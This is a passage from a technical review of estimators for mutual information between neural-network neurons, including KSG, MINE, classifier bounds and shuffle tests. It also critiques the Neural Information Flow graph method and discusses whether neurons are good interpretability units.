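ReLU neurons are a problem for the KSG estimator, however, because they output exactly zero for many inputs. Suppose each of two neurons is zero for 500 of 1,000 samples, and both are zero for 400. For one of those 400 samples, the third nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so no point is strictly closer and both counts are zero. The formula then gives $\psi(3) + \psi(1000) - 2\psi(1)$, or 9.0 nats, but the correct pointwise value is $\ln\big(0.4/(0.5\times0.5)\big)$, or 0.47 nats. *Quantifying the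 informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses this type of estimator, warns of significant bias from duplicate values and suggests adding noise or transforming the variables.

*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017), by Gao, Sreeram Kannan, Oh and Viswanath, gives a cleaner solution. Where the $k$-th neighbour is at distance zero, their estimator replaces $k$ with the number of samples at the same position, and it includes ties in the horizontal and vertical counts. For the 400 samples above, this gives 0.47 nats, the same as simple counting. Where values do not repeat, it works much like ordinary KSG. They proved that the estimator converges to the true value, and in their experiments it did better than adding noise or rounding. It is the natural choice for a pair of ReLU neurons.

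### Trained estimators

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns estimation into a training problem. It uses a second neural network, the critic $T$, which takes a pair of activations and outputs a number. Some of the pairs are real, meaning both activations come from the same image. Others are shuffled, with the two activations taken from different images. Training adjusts the critic to maximise

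$$I(X;Y) = \sup_T\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,T(X,Y) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\,e^{T(X,Y)}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $\sup$ is the highest value any critic can reach.

The best critic outputs the pointwise mutual information. For the coin and its 90% accurate record, this is 0.848 bits when they agree and −2.322 bits when they differ. The critic's output then averages 0.531 bits over real pairs, and the second term is zero, so the formula gives the true mutual information. A critic that outputs half of each number gives an estimate of 0.43 bits. No critic can give an estimate above the true value on the full distribution, so MINE in principle gives a lower bound.

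In practice the critic has only a finite sample, and the second term depends on an average of exponentials, which a few rare pairs can dominate. Suppose a critic outputs 20 for every real pair and 0 for all 1,000 shuffled pairs it has seen. The formula returns 20 nats. But if one in 1,000 shuffled pairs would score 20 and the sample happened to include none of them, the second term should have been about 13.1, which leaves 6.9 nats. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use this argument to explain why MINE fails when mutual information is large. They also found an error in the theorem stating that a moderate number of samples gives accurate results. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that under some conditions the variance of such estimators grows exponentially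 with the true mutual information. In their experiments, existing estimators also violated basic properties of mutual information, including the data processing inequality.

*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) uses the mixed KSG estimator, EDGE and MINE to measure dependence between neurons. There is little reason to choose MINE for two single neurons, since it requires training a network for every pair and nearest-neighbour estimators already work well in this case.

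### Bounds from a classifier

If one of the variables is a label with a few possible values, we can train an ordinary classifier to predict it and convert the accuracy into information. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain a label can be if a classifier often guesses it correctly. For a yes/no label $Z$ whose values are equally common, a classifier that reads activation $X$ and is right with probability $a$ on new data gives

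$$I(Z;X) \ge 1 - H_b(a), \qquad H_b(a) = -a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

| Accuracy | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

At 90% accuracy, $H_b$ is 0.469, so the activation must contain at least 0.531 bits about the label. It may contain more. For example, a neuron that identifies the label with certainty for 80% of inputs and outputs zero for the rest has 0.8 bits about the label. The best classifier gets the first group right and guesses on the others, so its accuracy is also 90%. The lower bound assumes that we know the accuracy exactly. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be 88%, which guarantees only 0.47 bits.

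*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) estimated information this way with support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those limited to straight boundaries did very poorly on the paper's synthetic data, which was designed to have a curved boundary. A low bound therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, because the classifier may be too simple to detect it.

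A more serious problem arises with conditional mutual information. Venkatesh and colleagues used the chain rule,

$$I(Z;X_1 \mid X_2) = I(Z;X_1,X_2) - I(Z;X_2),$$

and put a classifier bound in place of each term on the right. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound of any kind. Suppose the true values are 0.60 and 0.50 bits, so the first neuron adds 0.10.

| Bound for both neurons | Bound for the second neuron | Difference |
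|---|---|---|
| 0.55 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 0.58 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 0.45 bits | 0.48 bits | −0.03 bits |

All six bounds are valid, yet the difference between two bounds can be too high, correct or negative. Guaranteeing a minimum for the difference would require an upper bound on the second term, which classifier accuracy cannot provide. Venkatesh and colleagues set negative results to zero, which makes sense for a single value but raises the average when the true value is near zero. Their measure also favours overestimates because it requires searching many groups of neurons for the largest conditional mutual information. Nearest-neighbour methods are an alternative, and *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends them to conditional mutual information for data with both discrete and continuous variables.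 These estimates have no guarantee, but they do not depend on how well two separate classifiers trained.

### Shuffle tests

A shuffle test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. We keep the first neuron's activations in order, randomly reorder the second's, and run the same estimator again. Reordering destroys any dependence between the two neurons but keeps each neuron's values, the number of samples and the bins. After 999 shuffles, we count how many shuffled estimates are at least as large as the original, add one and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this large if the neurons were independent.

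For the two unrelated neurons in 30-by-30 bins, the shuffled estimates would average about 0.49 nats and mostly fall within 0.04 of that. An original estimate of 0.50 would therefore not be unusual, but 0.60 would be strong evidence of dependence. Subtracting the shuffled average from the original estimate roughly corrects for bias. The test assumes that the samples are independent, so using 1,000 consecutive video frames would produce far too many false positives.

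Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 pairs between them, and even if all the pairs were independent, about 500 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.000005 here. A shuffle test needs at least 199,999 shuffles per pair to reach a p-value that low, or 2 billion mutual information estimates in total.

Using the largest value among all pairs to set a single threshold takes much less computation. In each round, we shuffle the images for one layer, using the same new order for all its neurons, then estimate mutual information for all 10,000 pairs and record the highest value. After 1,000 rounds, we use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold for every pair. This takes 10 million estimates and, if the layers are independent, has a 5% chance of producing any false links. Researchers who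 can accept some false links can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those they report.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that a dependence is strong or important. In a trained network, most neurons depend on the same images, so with enough data almost every pair will pass.

Another control, shuffling the labels before training, shows how high an estimate can get in a network that has learned nothing useful. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, a network with three layers of 25 neurons trained on shuffled labels identified the true class only 15.9% of the time, but its on/off patterns appeared to share 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits with the true labels. A wide network divides its inputs into regions so small that most contain a single class, regardless of training. Shuffling the recorded activations would not have revealed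 this, because the dependence between the patterns and the labels is real.

### From two neurons to whole layers

Estimating the dependence between two neurons is a two-dimensional problem, and a few thousand samples cover a plane reasonably well. For two layers of 100 neurons each, the problem has 200 dimensions, and even a sample's nearest neighbour is far away. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, which *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) attributes to the exponential growth of possible response patterns. The paper avoids it by assuming that neurons respond independently of each other given the stimulus. That assumption would be hard to defend for an artificial layer and a class label, because two images of the same digit differ in ways that affect many neurons at once.

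McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any method that guarantees, for every distribution, a result below the true mutual information with 99% probability. Given $N \ge 50$ samples, such a method returns at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats at least 96% of the time.

| Samples | Largest value they can certify |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 nats (27 bits) |
| 10,000 | 23.4 nats (34 bits) |
| 1,000,000 | 32.6 nats (47 bits) |

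The proof relies on the birthday paradox. If values are drawn uniformly from a set much larger than $N^2$, $N$ samples will probably contain no repeats. Such a sample looks the same whether the set is that large or infinite, so a guaranteed lower bound can't exceed the entropy of the smaller set, which is about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. Certifying 100 nats would take around $4\times10^{20}$ samples. The limit hardly matters for a pair of neurons that share one or two bits, but it rules out guarantees for layers that share hundreds. Estimates without a guarantee can exceed this limit and may still be correct.

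*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It covers nearest-neighbour methods, trained critics such as MINE, and MINDE, which uses diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data). No method performed best in every test. With one to three dimensions per variable, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than trained critics and needed much less computation. In one set of tests where each variable was a single number and the true mutual information was as high as 10 nats, raising the sample size from 500 to 10,000 reduced MINE's average error only from 1.67 to 1.36 nats.

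For images, the researchers controlled how often the two in a pair shared a class or brightness level, so they knew the true mutual information. The table gives the errors in nats.

| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs reduced to 16 numbers, paired by class | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Photographs reduced to 512 numbers, paired by class | 2.0 | Too slow | 0.04 | Unstable |
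| Raw digit images, paired by class | 2.0 | Too slow | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Raw digit images, paired by brightness | 5.0 | Too slow | 2.30 | 0.93 |

Compressing the data first mattered more than the choice between KSG and MINE. The results for compressed photographs look somewhat better than they should, because the network that compressed them already separated the classes well. MINDE did better when mutual information was very high, recovering about 100 of 128 nats for two Gaussian variables with 64 dimensions each. When Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to a uniform distribution, which leaves mutual information unchanged, MINDE recovered only 50 nats.

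Mutual information is hard to estimate even in two dimensions if the dependence is very strong. If one neuron's output is another's rounded to $n$ equally common levels, they share $\ln n$ nats, and it takes at least $n$ samples to see every level. For two Gaussian neurons with a correlation of 0.999999, the true value is 6.56 nats, but an error of one in a million in the correlation, roughly the rounding error of standard 32-bit numbers, can make the estimate infinite. Estimates for near-duplicate neurons therefore show little more than that their mutual information is very high.

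Newer estimators mostly improve on MINE and its relatives. One relative, InfoNCE, trains a critic to pick an activation's true partner from a batch of candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) introduces a version called InfoNCE-anchor. In tests with batches of 64 and true values from 2 to 10 bits, its estimates were closer to the true values than those of existing estimators on Gaussian data, digit images and text. *NMINE* (2026) describes a neural estimator of normalized mutual information, which rescales mutual information by the variables' entropies so that different pairs are easier to compare. It was more accurate than a KSG-based baseline on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. This doesn't contradict the benchmark, because normalized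 mutual information also requires entropy estimates, and the tests beyond Gaussian data were only preliminary.

Agreement between estimators is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Across 75 small ReLU networks, the pattern-based estimates of label information in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* correlated at 0.91 with binning estimates and 0.89 with KSG estimates. But two of the network designs had only 114 samples and an occupancy of at least 0.9, and under those conditions all counting-based estimators tend towards the same maximum.

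### Discrete variables with many values

Discrete variables don't need binning, but they can still have too many possible values to estimate probabilities by counting. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies a mixture-of-experts language model, in which a router at each layer sends every token (a word or part of one) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The router picks 4 of 32 experts at each of the model's 24 layers, so one layer has 35,960 possible sets and two layers have 1.3 billion combinations.

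Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the mutual information between layers by counting which sets of experts the router used across about 100 million tokens. If the router used all sets equally often and independently at each layer, the estimate would still be about 3.8 bits between any two layers, even though the true value would be zero. The actual bias is probably much smaller because the router uses some sets far more than others, with an estimated entropy averaging 8.6 bits per layer out of a maximum of 15.1. Nuriyev and Kulp expected little bias in these entropies but used the mutual information values "primarily for qualitative comparison", which seems right. Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with each other, while layers around layer 11 shared less with both earlier and later ones.

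Fano's inequality works better here than counting. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of tokens from the expert choices at all layers, out of a vocabulary of 201,088. With that many possible answers, the general form of the inequality adds a term for wrong guesses:

$$H_b(0.088) + 0.088\log_2(201{,}087) = 1.98 \text{ bits}.$$

Once the expert choices are known, an average of at most about 2 bits of uncertainty remain about each token. Establishing this bound doesn't require counting combinations of expert sets.

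### The cost of measuring every pair

A graph of dependences needs a value for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 pairs, and two layers of 10,000 have 100 million. Davis and colleagues note that the total computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of their width. The times below are for one processor and 1,000 samples, assuming 0.1 milliseconds per pair for counting, 10 milliseconds for KSG and 10 seconds to train MINE.

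| Estimator | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in bins | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| KSG | 1.7 minutes | 12 days |
| MINE | 28 hours | 32 years |

Running a thousand shuffles multiplies each running time by 1,000. KSG would then take 28 hours for the narrow layers and 32 years for the wide ones. The pairs can be processed independently, so 1,000 processors would cut the 32 years to 12 days. MINE with shuffling would still take too long to be practical.

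Correlation takes far less computation. A single matrix multiplication gives the correlations for all 100 million pairs, usually within seconds, and the earlier formula for Gaussian variables converts them into bits. Venkatesh and colleagues switched to a correlation-based estimate of this kind for their largest network, which had five hidden layers of six neurons. However, this estimate misses dependences that leave the correlation at zero, such as that between a neuron and the one that outputs its absolute value. For wide layers, a reasonable compromise is to screen all pairs with correlation and coarse bins, then run KSG on the pairs that either method picks out.

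## How Neural Information Flow builds a graph of dependences between neurons

Neural Information Flow (NIF) assigns a value to every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers and uses these values as edge weights in a graph. Davis and colleagues introduced NIF at a 2019 workshop and presented a revised version at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in 2020. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a deep network by combining information theory with network science, the study of graphs. In their drawings, a thicker edge means more information, a larger node is more central, and nodes of the same colour belong to one tightly connected group.

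The drawings of the graph are easy to read but hard to interpret. The edge formula, as printed, does not measure the information two neurons share, and a list of activations would also show most of what the published experiments found.

### The edge formula

Let $X$ stand for all the activations $X_1, \dots, X_n$ of one layer, and let $Q_k$ be the activation of a neuron in the next layer. Davis and colleagues approximate the mutual information between neuron $i$ and $Q_k$ as

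$$I(X_i;Q_k) \approx I(X;Q_k) - \beta\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} I(X_i;X_j).$$

Davis and colleagues call $I(X;Q_k)$ the relevance. The sum is the redundancy, which is the total information neuron $i$ shares with each neuron numbered before it in the same layer. The constant $\beta$ weights the redundancy and is set to 0.0005 in the ICASSP version. $X$ can also be the input features and $Q_k$ can be an output, so the formula covers every edge in the network.

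The relevance depends on the whole layer and not on $i$, so it is the same for every neuron. Suppose $Q$ copies $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an independent fair coin flip. The layer has one bit of information about $Q$ and no redundancy, so both edges get 1 bit, even though $X_2$ shares no information with $Q$. A misprint seems unlikely, because Davis and colleagues describe the same calculation in words on a poster. They take the information between a layer and one neuron, then remove the redundancy within the layer.

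The next table adds a third neuron. $X_1$ is a fair coin that $Q$ copies, $X_2$ matches $X_1$ nine times in ten, and $X_3$ is an unrelated fair coin.

| Neuron | True $I(X_i;Q)$ | Formula, $\beta = 0.0005$ | Formula, $\beta = 1$ | Formula, $\beta = 1$, numbered in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
| $X_2$, the record | 0.531 bits | 0.9997 bits | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
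| $X_3$, unrelated | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With $\beta$ at 0.0005, the three edges are practically identical. With $\beta$ at 1, they differ, but the result depends on how we number the neurons, which is arbitrary. Numbering them in reverse gives the lowest value to the only neuron that $Q$ copies.

The relevance is also the neuron's entropy, because the layer determines $Q$ exactly. With binned activations and a small $\beta$, the thickness of every edge into a neuron is therefore about equal to that neuron's entropy. For a neuron that is either on or off, every incoming edge has about 1 bit if the neuron is on for half the images, and about 0.469 bits if it is on for one in ten. The graph then shows how much each neuron varies, but hardly anything about where its input comes from.

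The 2019 version also has a problem because it estimates relevance and redundancy with a single MINE critic. Training adjusts this critic to maximise the relevance minus $\beta$ times the redundancy, which favours critics that underestimate redundancy, and MINE's estimate has no lower limit. For the coin and its record, which share 0.37 nats, a critic that outputs −20 when they agree and 0 when they differ gives an estimate of −17.3 nats. Subtracting $\beta$ times this estimate from the relevance would add 17.3 nats to the edge at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.009 nats at $\beta = 0.0005$. The error is limited because the same critic must also produce a high relevance estimate.

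Davis and colleagues prove that joint training gives a value at least as high as training separate critics and subtracting their estimates. Unlike the value from MINE alone, the combined value is not a lower bound, even in principle. KSG and EDGE, the other two estimators in the ICASSP version, have no critic to train, so they estimate the two parts separately.

### The feature-selection rule behind the formula

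The formula comes from research on feature selection, which picks a small set of useful inputs for a classifier. Davis and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Bollacker and Ghosh, but Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, had already published a rule that looks very similar. It starts by choosing the feature with the most information about the class $C$. It then repeatedly adds the feature $f$ with the highest score

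$$I(C;f) - \beta\sum_{s\in S} I(f;s),$$

where $S$ is the set of features chosen so far.

| | Battiti's rule | NIF |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Information in one candidate feature | Information in the whole layer |
| Redundancy with | Features already chosen | Neurons with lower numbers |
| $\beta$ | 0.5 to 1 | 0.0005 |
| Use of the result | Choosing the next feature | Weight of an edge |

Battiti's rule gives the right scores in the example of the three neurons. If we treat $Q$ as the class, the rule picks $X_1$ first. With $\beta = 1$, it then scores the record at 0.531 − 0.531 = 0 bits and the unrelated coin at 0 − 0 = 0 bits, which is correct because neither neuron adds information about $Q$ once we know $X_1$. The rule still depends on the order in which it picks neurons, but the data determine that order.

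Battiti described the sum over pairs as a heuristic that needs testing on each problem. In *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) derive what it leaves out. The exact gain from adding feature $X_k$ to the set $S$, when predicting $Y$, is

$$I(X_k;Y\mid S) = I(X_k;Y) - I(X_k;S) + I(X_k;S\mid Y).$$

The last part, called conditional redundancy, raises the score when features depend on each other more strongly within a class than overall. Battiti's rule omits it. Suppose $Y$ is 1 if two independent fair coins differ and 0 if they match, and we have already chosen one coin as a feature. The other coin's relevance and redundancy are both zero, so the rule gives it a score of zero, but its conditional redundancy and the true gain from adding it are both 1 bit.

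Brown and colleagues interpret a $\beta$ near 1 as accepting the measured dependence between features, and a $\beta$ near zero as a strong belief that the features are independent and any measured dependence is spurious. Using 0.0005, as NIF does, is very close to assuming that the neurons in a layer are independent, which is a poor assumption because they all respond to the same inputs.

There may be a practical reason for such a small value, however. The redundancy sum grows with the number of earlier neurons. If every pair in a layer of 100 shares 0.5 bits, the sum reaches 49.5 bits for the last neuron. With $\beta = 1$, most edge values would then be far below zero. With $\beta = 0.0005$, the formula subtracts about 0.02 bits, which is too little to distort the edge values or correct for redundancy. mRMR, a later selection rule that Brown and colleagues discuss, avoids the problem by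 dividing the sum by the number of features already chosen, which would leave 0.5 bits.

The simplest repair to NIF is to drop the formula and estimate $I(X_i;Q_k)$ directly for each pair. The graph then has the known faults of pairwise mutual information, such as links from common drivers, but each edge value describes the two neurons it connects. Another option is to use the chain rule to divide the layer's total information among its neurons. For the three neurons above, this gives 1, 0 and 0 bits in the original order. In reverse order, $X_3$ gets 0, $X_2$ gets 0.531 and $X_1$ gets 0.469. The shares always add up to the correct total, but each one depends on how the neurons are numbered unless we average over all orders.

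### Central neurons

Once every edge has a value, NIF uses betweenness centrality to find the neurons that matter most in the graph. This measure counts how often a node $v$ lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$B(v) = \sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. A railway junction that lies on most of the shortest routes between other stations would have a high score.

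The edges of an information graph do not have lengths. A high value should presumably mean that two neurons are close, but Davis and colleagues give no rule for converting values into lengths, and the choice of rule can determine which neuron is central. Suppose an input connects to an output through neuron A, with edges of 0.9 and 0.1 bits, and through neuron B, with edges of 0.25 and 0.3 bits. The shorter path runs through B if an edge's length is the reciprocal of its value, but through A if the length is one minus the value.

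| Length of an edge with value $v$ | Route through A | Route through B | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every edge | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| $1/v$ | 11.1 | 7.3 | B |
| $-\log_2 v$ | 3.5 | 3.7 | A |
| $v$ itself | 1.0 | 0.55 | B |

The last row places strongly dependent neurons far apart, which is backwards. This is an easy mistake, since it happens whenever someone passes information values unchanged to software that expects distances.

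Scaling the values can also change which route is shorter when the length is $1/v$. Davis and colleagues normalised the values within each layer for their drawing. If we divide each layer's values by the largest one, the route through A becomes the shorter one, at 4.0 against 4.6. With the logarithm, such scaling adds the same amount to every route from input to output, so the order stays the same. But the logarithm requires values of at most 1, because larger ones would have negative lengths.

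Betweenness also assumes that whatever moves through the graph takes the shortest route. This makes sense for train passengers, but a neuron in a fully connected network passes its activation to every neuron in the next layer at once. If ten hidden neurons lie on routes of almost equal length between two endpoints, betweenness credits only the one on the shortest route for that pair.

### Communities

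To group the neurons, Davis and colleagues look for the division into communities with the highest modularity,

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\Big[A_{ij} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big]\delta(g_i,g_j).$$

In a weighted graph, $A_{ij}$ is the value of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total value of all edges at node $i$, and $m$ is the total value of all edges in the graph. $\delta$ is 1 if both nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. We would expect an edge value of $k_ik_j/2m$ by chance, so a division scores well if the edges inside its communities are stronger than that. The constant $\gamma$ controls the resolution, and lowering it produces more and smaller communities.

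This version of chance allows an edge between any two nodes, but neurons in the same layer are never connected. Suppose four inputs connect to five hidden neurons and every edge has a value of 1, so the graph has no groups.

| Pair | Actual edge value | Expected by the standard formula | Expected if only edges between layers can exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Two hidden neurons | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
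| Input and hidden neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The standard formula therefore treats every pair of neurons within a layer as unusually weakly connected and every pair across the two layers as unusually strongly connected.

In a network with one hidden layer, every edge connects a hidden neuron to an input or output. If a community has a share $p$ of the total edge value on the hidden side and a share $q$ on the other side, the standard formula at $\gamma = 1$ overestimates by $((p-q)/2)^2$ the share of edge value expected inside the community by chance. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, for example, the expected share is 0.12, but the formula uses 0.16. The error is zero when $p = q$, so the method favours communities with equal shares on both sides, regardless of what the network has learned.

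A better comparison would be to shuffle the edge values between each pair of layers, search for communities again, and repeat this many times. Communities in the real graph would be worth interpreting only if its modularity were clearly higher than that of the shuffled graphs. Retraining the network from different initial random weights would also help, since a grouping that disappears is unlikely to explain how the network solves its task.

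### Results on Iris and Banknote

Davis and colleagues tried NIF on two small datasets with four input features each. Iris has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and Banknote has image statistics of genuine and forged banknotes. All their networks used ReLU and were at least 96% accurate on held-out data.

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Iris, one hidden layer of five neurons | Three neurons are central and two have no connections; the graph has three communities |
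| Banknote, one hidden layer | A strong edge links feature 1 to hidden neuron 5, and the two form their own community |
| Banknote, two hidden layers | Two neurons in each hidden layer are silent |

The activations explain most of the Iris result. Hidden neurons 3 and 5 output zero for every flower, so they have no mutual information with anything. Centrality adds little here because, with edges of equal length, any three active neurons would get the same scores, regardless of what they had learned. An active neuron lies on a third of the shortest routes for each of the 12 input-output pairs, so it scores 4, while neurons 3 and 5 score 0.

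The Iris drawing also conflicts with the printed formula. Under the formula, edges into a silent neuron are zero because its entropy is zero, but edges from a silent neuron to an output would have that output's full entropy, because the relevance covers the whole hidden layer. Davis and colleagues probably used the mutual information between single neurons in practice, since they report that the silent neurons have no connections. Their handling of small samples also suggests this. Because NIF converged poorly on so few flowers, they assumed that the input features were independent. That assumption removes the redundancy, so the printed formula would make all four edges into any hidden neuron equal.

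The choice of calculation also affects how to interpret the Banknote result. The printed formula always gives feature 1 the highest or joint highest value at every hidden neuron, because no feature comes before it. If they used this formula, the strong edge from feature 1 could be an effect of the numbering. The edge is a real dependence if they used single pairs instead, but it still isn't evidence that the network relies on that dependence.

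They then set the weights and biases of the silent neurons to zero and were surprised to find no loss of accuracy. The network's outputs for the same inputs could not have changed, because these ReLU neurons already output zero and would still do so with zero weights and biases. The outputs could differ only for a new input that would have activated one of these neurons.

One pass over the data can find silent neurons from their activations, without estimating any mutual information. Checking activations is also a safer way to choose which neurons to remove, because a neuron with zero information can still affect the scores. A sigmoid neuron stuck at 1 also has zero information, but if its weight to one category's score is 3, setting it to zero lowers that score by 3 for every input and could change many answers. Removing it safely requires adding 3 to that score's bias.

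The ICASSP version also plots accuracy as more weights are set to zero. The curve levels out near 33%, which is what guessing would achieve on Iris because its three species are equally common. Any order of removal would end near chance once no useful weights remained, so the final level is not evidence for NIF. A better test is whether accuracy falls later with NIF than when the same number of weights are removed at random or by size. Later pruning methods face the harder problem of choosing among active neurons.

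### Single images and convolutional channels

The values so far are averages over a dataset. To explain the network's answer for one image, the ICASSP version uses pointwise mutual information, which can be negative. A negative edge means that these activations occur together less often than they would by chance, which doesn't imply that one neuron suppresses the other. Single values are also noisier than averages. KSG calculates one term per sample, and averaging 1,000 terms partly cancels their errors, but the explanation of one image uses only one term.

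The convolutional version also uses one node per channel instead of one per output. A channel is all the outputs that one filter produces across an image, and Davis and colleagues average them to get the node's value. A layer with 64 channels of 28 by 28 positions then has 64 nodes instead of 50,176. This reduces the number of pairs to estimate between two such layers from 2.5 billion to 4,096.

Averaging makes the calculation possible, but it discards the position of each response. Suppose a filter responds to vertical strokes, and two symbols differ only in having the stroke on the left or the right. The filter's channel has the same average for both, so it appears to carry no information about which symbol is present. The next layer still receives the full grid of outputs and can use it to distinguish the symbols.

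### Neurons or learned features as nodes

Later researchers still draw networks as graphs, but they mostly base the edges on causal effects instead of mutual information. In circuit tracing, they look for the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour, usually in a language model. Researchers have long disputed whether the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers (known as MLP layers) are the right nodes.

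Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

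Polysemantic neurons make the edges of an information graph harder to interpret. Suppose cats and cars each appear in a tenth of the images and never together, and a later neuron is on exactly when there is a cat.

| Node in the earlier layer | Mutual information with the cat neuron |
|---|---|
| Neuron that is on for cats or cars | 0.269 bits |
| Separate cat feature | 0.469 bits |
| Separate car feature | 0.016 bits |

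The edge from the mixed neuron is more than half as strong as the edge from the cat feature, but its value does not show that only the cats matter.

Many researchers therefore switched to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations by combining a few features from a list much longer than the layer. Using these features as nodes could separate cats from cars. But the graph would describe the second network's approximation, and if each layer had 16 times as many features as neurons, there would be 256 times as many pairs of nodes between layers.

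Several studies from 2026 make a strong case for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, blaming problems in the network's architecture and weak tools instead. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

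Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". A preliminary audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of the apparent mixing of functions comes from neurons that gradually extend to related cases. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If a neuron's poles do have separate functions, an information graph should arguably give each neuron two nodes.

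These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also warns that a neuron with a clear meaning could have a different role when it fires with another. This second objection matters more for a graph with one number per pair of neurons, because better labels for single neurons would not answer it.

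Part of the dispute comes from judging neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

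Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem to be reasonable nodes for many purposes, even if some mix several roles.

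Mutual information may still be a poor choice for the edges. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a mixture-of-experts model ran, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If we record only whether an activation is in the top 3%, the bottom 3% or between them, the neuron has 0.39 bits of entropy. Sorting its activations into ten equally filled bins gives 3.32 bits, mostly from variation in the middle range. A standard estimate of mutual information could therefore mainly reflect weak activations that the model can largely do without.

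A graph of a language model also needs edges between layers that are not neighbours. Shone and Dunlap describe how each MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. A neuron in layer 3 can therefore affect layer 20 directly. A NIF graph of a model with 32 layers would need edges for all 496 pairs of layers, not just the 31 neighbouring pairs.

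## Combining edge values into paths and feature attributions

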